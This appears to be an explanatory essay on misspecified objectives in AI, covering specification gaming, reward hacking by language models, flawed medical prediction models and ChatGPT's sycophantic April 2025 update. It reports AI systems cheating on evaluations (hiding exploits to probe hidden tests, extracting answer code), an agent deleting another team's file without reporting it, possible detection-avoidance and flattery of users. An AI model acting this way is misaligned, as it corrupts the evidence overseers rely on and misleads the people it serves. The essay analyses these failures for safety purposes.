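Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a gap between what the designers want and the objective they use in training, and goal misgeneralisation to a gap between that objective and the system's behaviour.

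An agent's score often shows whether the problem is specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. The boat outscored human players, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin had moved. Monitoring the reward after deployment can therefore reveal goal misgeneralisation, but to detect specification gaming, people have to check something the reward does not measure, such as whether the boat finishes the race.

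A low score could also mean that the agent has become incompetent. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. Let p_agt be the path's probability under agents that pursue a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and let p_dev be its probability under a range of policies that pursue no goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new conditions together with p_agt > p_dev on average. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was pursuing a goal when it walked reliably to the goal's old location. For a policy that got stuck when it started from a new place, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for modern systems people still have to judge by watching.

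### What an incomplete objective can cost

The boat's reward left out finishing the race. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when, in general, such an omission does serious damage. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all keep increasing. A robot receives a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising its score on that objective as far as it can.

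Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the state could not be final.

Suppose an operator has 10 units to split between speed and safety, and the true value is √speed + √safety. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. If the robot's objective includes only speed, it will put all 10 units into speed. This raises √speed from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16.

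In this example the loss is limited because safety cannot fall below zero. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose, for example, that safety can fall below zero, as when an operator skips maintenance. Each unit below zero frees one more unit for speed and lowers the true value by one.

| Speed | Safety | Measured term (√speed) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
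| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 16 | −6 | 4.00 | −2.00 |
| 25 | −15 | 5.00 | −10.00 |

The measured term improves in every row. An operator who starts in the top row sees a real benefit at first, which makes the objective look sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. The true value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

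The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that for any level of true value, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if the benefits of each attribute keep shrinking relative to the resources needed to increase it, under some further technical assumptions. The second is that an attribute missing from the robot's objective can fall far enough. If both hold, a robot that pursues an incomplete objective to the limit will eventually push the true value below any level people name, however low.

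Real systems may not meet these conditions. A system may stop long before the limit, and attributes do not always compete, since a well-maintained machine may also run faster. But an analyst can use the conditions to replace a vague worry with specific questions about what the objective leaves out, how far that attribute can fall, and what the system gains by lowering it. In the boat race, the scarce resource was time, and circling in the lagoon left less of it for racing.

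Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from its objective at its present level, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. In practice it is hard to make a system protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to update the objective as conditions change. In the table, speed is worth pursuing from the top row until the split is even, and then the operator has to stop the robot or change its objective. Updating works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere when they change its objective. In 1960, Wiener similarly wanted people's understanding to keep pace with their machines.

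In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true score. They prove that almost no proxy meets this standard when the agent can choose from all possible policies, including random mixtures of actions. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies. This supports restricting what a system can do, but it does not show that training will find a way to game a hackable proxy, or that the loss would be large.

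### Language models that cheat on tests

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software and solve problems, often with a program that checks each answer. A model can pass such a check without doing the work, for example by finding the answer key. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training on feedback may also reward a model for appearing correct. When an agent takes many actions, even a small difference between its learned objective and the intended one can affect much of what it does before anyone notices.

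METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wanted to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

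METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

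The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If it discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

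Unlike the boat's exploit, which spoiled a game score, Sol's spoiled a measurement that people use to judge how dangerous a model might be. Specification gaming can therefore damage the evidence that pre-deployment analysis relies on.

There are reasons for caution about the finding. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. However, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating in its own documentation.

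Later tests found large differences between models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit this behaviour.

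In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its own test. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case that comes closer to real harm than a stolen answer. An agent assigned to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

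Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test and 11% in CheatBench. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on others. Still, rates vary so widely within each test that developers' choices probably matter a great deal.

Goal misgeneralisation in language models is less well documented. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems. In one, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it did not need. Any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and no known example comes close to the scale that predictions of catastrophe require.

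The objection is fair when it comes to catastrophe. Shah and colleagues found a case in a language model with 280 billion parameters, but it was mild. The model had learned from its examples to ask a question before answering, so it asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Sol was capable enough to find and exploit hidden tests, so its cheating is hard to blame entirely on misunderstanding the task.

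### What a model learns from cheating

A model that earns reward by cheating in training may learn a wrong lesson that carries over to other tasks. This would combine the faults of the two game-playing agents, because a faulty reward would have taught the wrong lesson.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. Bordoloi (2025), in *The Cheating Machine*, describes the result as reward hacking that spirals into sabotage and deceit. This is more worrying than cheating on a test, because it could also affect someone who asks the model for help with an unrelated task.

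*SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long software projects, cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in only 1% of the examples in an early stage of training led to severe cheating in the reinforcement learning that followed. Developers who check only the later stage for faulty rewards could miss the cause.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines how cheating may also spread between agents that work together. The researchers checked their detection method by reading 400 programs it had labelled as cheating, and all 400 were. This shows that the method raises few false alarms, but not how much cheating it misses.

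*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) cites work from October 2025 on a proposed remedy called "inoculation prompting", in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better in use. The idea is that a model that cheats because it was told to has less reason to learn that cheating is generally acceptable. This changes what the model learns from the faulty reward without correcting the reward itself.

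Developers can also train a model not to cheat, but this makes a low rate of detected cheating harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. It also cautions that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

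## Two medical models, one stopped before use and one in use for years

The game-playing agents and language models chose their own actions. Many models used in hospitals only produce a number, such as a patient's risk of dying, and doctors or administrators decide what to do with it. Such a model can steer care away from the people who need it most, even though it makes no plans and does not seek money, access or continued operation. In the 1990s, researchers stopped one such model before any patient's care depended on it. Health systems across the United States were still using another when researchers reported its flaw in 2019.

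### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. This would save money, and it would also be safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

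One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It recorded 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

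The project also tried a less accurate method that learned rules people could read. On one dataset, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than those without. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for a patient who stays out of hospital.

The rule did match the records, however. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall.

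Some invented figures show why acting on the rule would be dangerous. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, but 25% would die if doctors sent them home. Among other patients, 11% die. The records contain only the 5% and 11% death rates, so an accurate model will rank asthma patients among the safest. A hospital that follows the model will send them home, and their death rate will rise from 5% to 25%.

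The model estimates patients' risk of death under the care they usually receive. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk of death without admission. Using the first risk as a proxy for the second leaves out the benefit of the usual care, so the model underestimates the danger most for the patients whom hospital care helps most.

Testing on more patients from the same records would not have revealed this, because the same doctors' decisions shaped all of those records. The asthma rule made predictions more accurate, so a model without it would probably have scored slightly worse.

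Nobody saw the rule inside the neural network, since its weights do not translate into readable rules. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the pattern because the less powerful rule-based method had. Logistic regression had learned it too, but that model was easy to repair by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number.

The researchers also knew ways to repair the network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended against admitting them. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression.

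This decision had a drawback, because a less accurate model also sends some patients to the wrong place. But the researchers had measured accuracy on records in which the asthma rule counted as correct, so the network's higher accuracy may have come partly from patterns that would have hurt patients.

Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of readable model to the data on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each curve and redraw it. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. On this dataset at least, the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

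The new model learned the asthma rule again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation. A readable model is therefore a safeguard only if somebody with medical knowledge questions what it has learned. Checking a model this way gets harder as models grow. The paper's second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine one by one.

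An analyst in the 1990s needed to ask what doctors had done for these patients before the outcome was known, and whether doctors would still do it once they followed the model. A doctor who treated pneumonia could have raised the problem of asthma without seeing any model.

### The care-management algorithm

Health systems used the second model to choose patients for extra help. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who will benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United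 States each year.

The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Cost was a proxy for need, which seemed reasonable because sicker people generally have higher costs, insurance claims already record costs, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Predicting costs was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they did this.

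Independent researchers can rarely examine how a commercial algorithm works. In this case they had its inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' health records from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. For each score, they looked at the patients' later medical costs and at how ill they were, based on the number of active chronic conditions and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

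A score is *calibrated* across two groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. If R is the score and Y the outcome, this means E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]. The algorithm was roughly calibrated when Y was cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, for example, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The model failed when Y was illness, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

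This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insured people may still lack transport, time off work or child care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and distrust of doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

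Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. In an invented example, each illness leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly would then predict $8,000 for both a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. Leaving race out of the data would not remove this gap, because the difference in spending is already in the costs.

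To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know for certain in advance, so the result is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

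The researchers ran a second experiment to test what an algorithm could achieve. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different quantity. They then looked at the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
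|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only what the model predicted almost doubled the share of Black patients. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, so a health system that cared only about spending could defend the original choice. But the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead.

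Doctors were supposed to act as a safeguard. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, the system showed the doctor information from the patient's records and prompted the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have given 26.9%. The doctors probably corrected so little partly because they considered patients one at a time, and the fault shows up only when thousands of patients are compared.

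The study measured who was selected for the programmes, but not how many people became sicker because they missed out. How much harm this caused depends on how much the programmes help, and they are widely considered effective.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version.

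The fix needed no new kind of algorithm, so the developers could have made it before the model scored any patients. An analyst would have had to use a direct measure of illness to check whether people with equal needs had equal values of the proxy.

### What exposed each fault

Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a readable model, and found the problem with costs by checking data on illness. Each method would probably have missed the other fault. A readable version of the cost model would have shown that past illness and past spending raise predicted costs, which is true and looks sensible. Data on what happened to asthma patients would have confirmed the asthma rule, because those patients did die less often, and somebody had to know why they survived to see the danger.

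Both the asthma rule and what the CoinRun agent learned relied on a pattern that would not hold in use. With the asthma rule, the hospital would break the pattern by following the model, so deploying the model would itself cause the distribution shift.

Neither medical model planned anything, so they provide no evidence that an AI agent will gather resources or resist being switched off. They do show that a mismatched objective can cause harm even when a system has no instrumental goals. This matters for proposals, such as Özkural's, to make AI safe by building programs that only answer questions. The pneumonia network only answered questions, and its answer about asthma accurately described the records but could have killed patients if doctors had acted on it.

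An agent with the same kind of objective could do more damage. The cost model could only rank patients, so it caused harm only through the decisions people based on the ranking. An agent told to reduce costs could also act to cut spending on patients, for example by making appointments harder to book. This would reduce access to care, which its objective omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

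### How well people check clinical AI today

Most American hospitals that use predictive models now report checking them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey of hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records. The table shows the share of these hospitals that evaluated their models.

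| Type of check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

Practice is improving, since in 2023 only 63% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, only about half of those invited responded, and the figures for accuracy and bias do not separate checks made before use from later ones. The hospitals that check least may also have the most vulnerable patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluate their models less often than well-resourced ones.

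The kind of check matters as much as the number of checks. The care-management algorithm would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs, and even a test for racial bias that used costs as the outcome. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) recommends that developers justify their targets and proxies on clinical grounds before deployment, because a biased proxy can do well on conventional measures.

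Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 when tested at a large academic centre. It missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. The model failed at the task it was built for, and a basic local test of its accuracy before use could have found this.

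Regulatory approval is weak evidence that a medical device benefits patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to December 2025. They searched a trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on each device, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). They could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had tested just three devices on patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

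The Medical Republic reports in *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* that even those three studies had modest samples and little geographic variety, and that other countries have often treated FDA approval as sufficient for their own markets. The lack of trials does not show that the other devices are harmful. Some may do a job so limited, such as measuring a structure on a scan, that a trial that measured deaths would make little sense.

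Much of the testing that does take place uses past cases. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that 68.6% of device applications reported an analysis of past cases and 8.6% a formal clinical trial. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device. The asthma rule would pass an analysis of past cases.

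A hospital can also run a *silent trial*, in which it uses a model on current patients without letting the results influence their care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how one British hospital did this with a system that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and used the findings to prepare a safety case. A review led by Adelaide University found that hospitals differ greatly in how they run silent trials and what they measure, and that they lack clear guidelines (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

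A silent trial would have revealed the sepsis model's failures, since the hospital could have counted the cases it missed. It would have revealed the cost model's flaw only if somebody had compared the scores with how ill the patients were. It would not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care and the model's low risk estimates would have kept matching the outcomes.

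To find a fault like the asthma rule, people have to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the model. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends making this estimate from past records, in addition to running silent trials. Estimating from records involves comparing similar patients who received different care, so it works poorly when nearly all patients of one kind received the same care, as the asthma patients did.

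A randomised trial avoids this difficulty by comparing patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors do not. Such trials are feasible, and some have good results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) describes an Italian trial with 685 patients in which AI helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during bowel examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI, compared with 40.4% when they did not. Detection is a proxy for preventing cancer, though a fairly direct one.

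But a randomised trial exposes some patients to a system's faults in order to measure them. The researchers in the 1990s project had planned a clinical trial of their pneumonia models, and they ruled out the neural network beforehand because they did not want to discover its other mistakes on real patients.

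## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Doctors and administrators stood between the medical models and the patients, but people ask a chatbot about their health, quarrels and plans with nobody else there to comment on the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

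### A reward for being liked

According to the first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and few of them would have objected to that aim.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and included more recent data.

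Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example of how this can happen, a user plans to spend her savings on a café that nobody will visit. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

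| Weight on approval | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to the weight on approval. With either change alone, the candid answer still gets a higher reward than the flattering one, so testing the changes one at a time reveals no problem. With both changes, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, and training favours flattery.

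Here, user approval is a proxy for usefulness, and flattery is a form of specification gaming, like the boat circling in the lagoon. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before she finds out whether the advice was good. In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) describes a more serious example, in which a Reddit user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to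 comment on that case, but it has acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

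### What the checks before release measured

OpenAI ran several checks on the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations used prepared sets of questions to test the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured some other misbehaviour, such as invented facts and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to block a release. A model can pass most of these tests and still flatter someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, because that person is not malicious.

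OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. The company looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tried several candidates, and users preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

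The A/B test had the same weakness as judging the care-management algorithm by how well it predicted costs. Training had rewarded the model for user approval, and the test then measured approval, so flattering users would help a model do well on it.

Finally, experts in model behaviour talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy.

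OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few experts' subjective impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' vibe checks.

The numbers had little bearing on the question the testers had raised, even though there were several of them against one impression. A sycophantic model is about as likely as a candid one to score well in mathematics, and probably more likely to win high approval. Only the testers' unease pointed to the fault, so it deserved more weight than the other results, or at least a delay while somebody investigated it.

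OpenAI could have investigated this risk before release. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. An analyst who asked what earns a thumbs-up without helping the user would soon have thought of flattery. One simple test is to describe the same quarrel to the model from each side and see whether it tells both people that they are right.

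### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. The second account added changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if it had only qualitative evidence and the A/B results looked good.
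- It would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes add an early "alpha" phase for volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The models improved on OpenAI's measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy. GPT-5's main model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on OpenAI's new offline test. In OpenAI's early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a further update in October, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

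These figures come from OpenAI, but they have some outside support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which assesses media and technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. OpenAI also introduced the promised choice of personalities. Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether OpenAI keeps its most important promise, which was to let qualitative judgement block a release even when the metrics are good.

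### What flattery does to people's judgement

Controlled experiments can test whether sycophancy does harm beyond annoying people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. On general requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

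In three further experiments, 2,405 people received answers that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct in a personal conflict. Those who received endorsing answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, human-like or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
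| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the differences were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither giving the answers a machine-like tone nor labelling them as AI-generated made participants significantly less susceptible. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return for similar advice.

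The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The results also do not show how people would have judged their conflicts without a chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. The longest of their five studies randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of three kinds of chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The sycophantic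 version did not significantly change how much time people spent with others or how open they were to being wrong.

Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. After she sees an example d, her belief in each hypothesis h becomes proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), the probability of the example under that hypothesis times her earlier belief in it. This works if the example comes from the real world, but a sycophantic chatbot draws it from the hypothesis she has just stated.

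Suppose that 100 people each give rule A a 60% chance and rule B a 40% chance. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that the answer is A, and forty say B. If it keeps giving each person examples that fit their answer, sixty end up almost certain of A and forty almost certain of B. Everyone is more confident, but the group is no closer to the truth, because its average belief in A is still about 60%, whichever rule is true.

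Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something like "increases by two". Among participants who saw random examples of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% did when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game in its usual way. When the model was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% did, which suggests that the choice of examples hindered people more than the praise. The task was artificial and lasted about five minutes.

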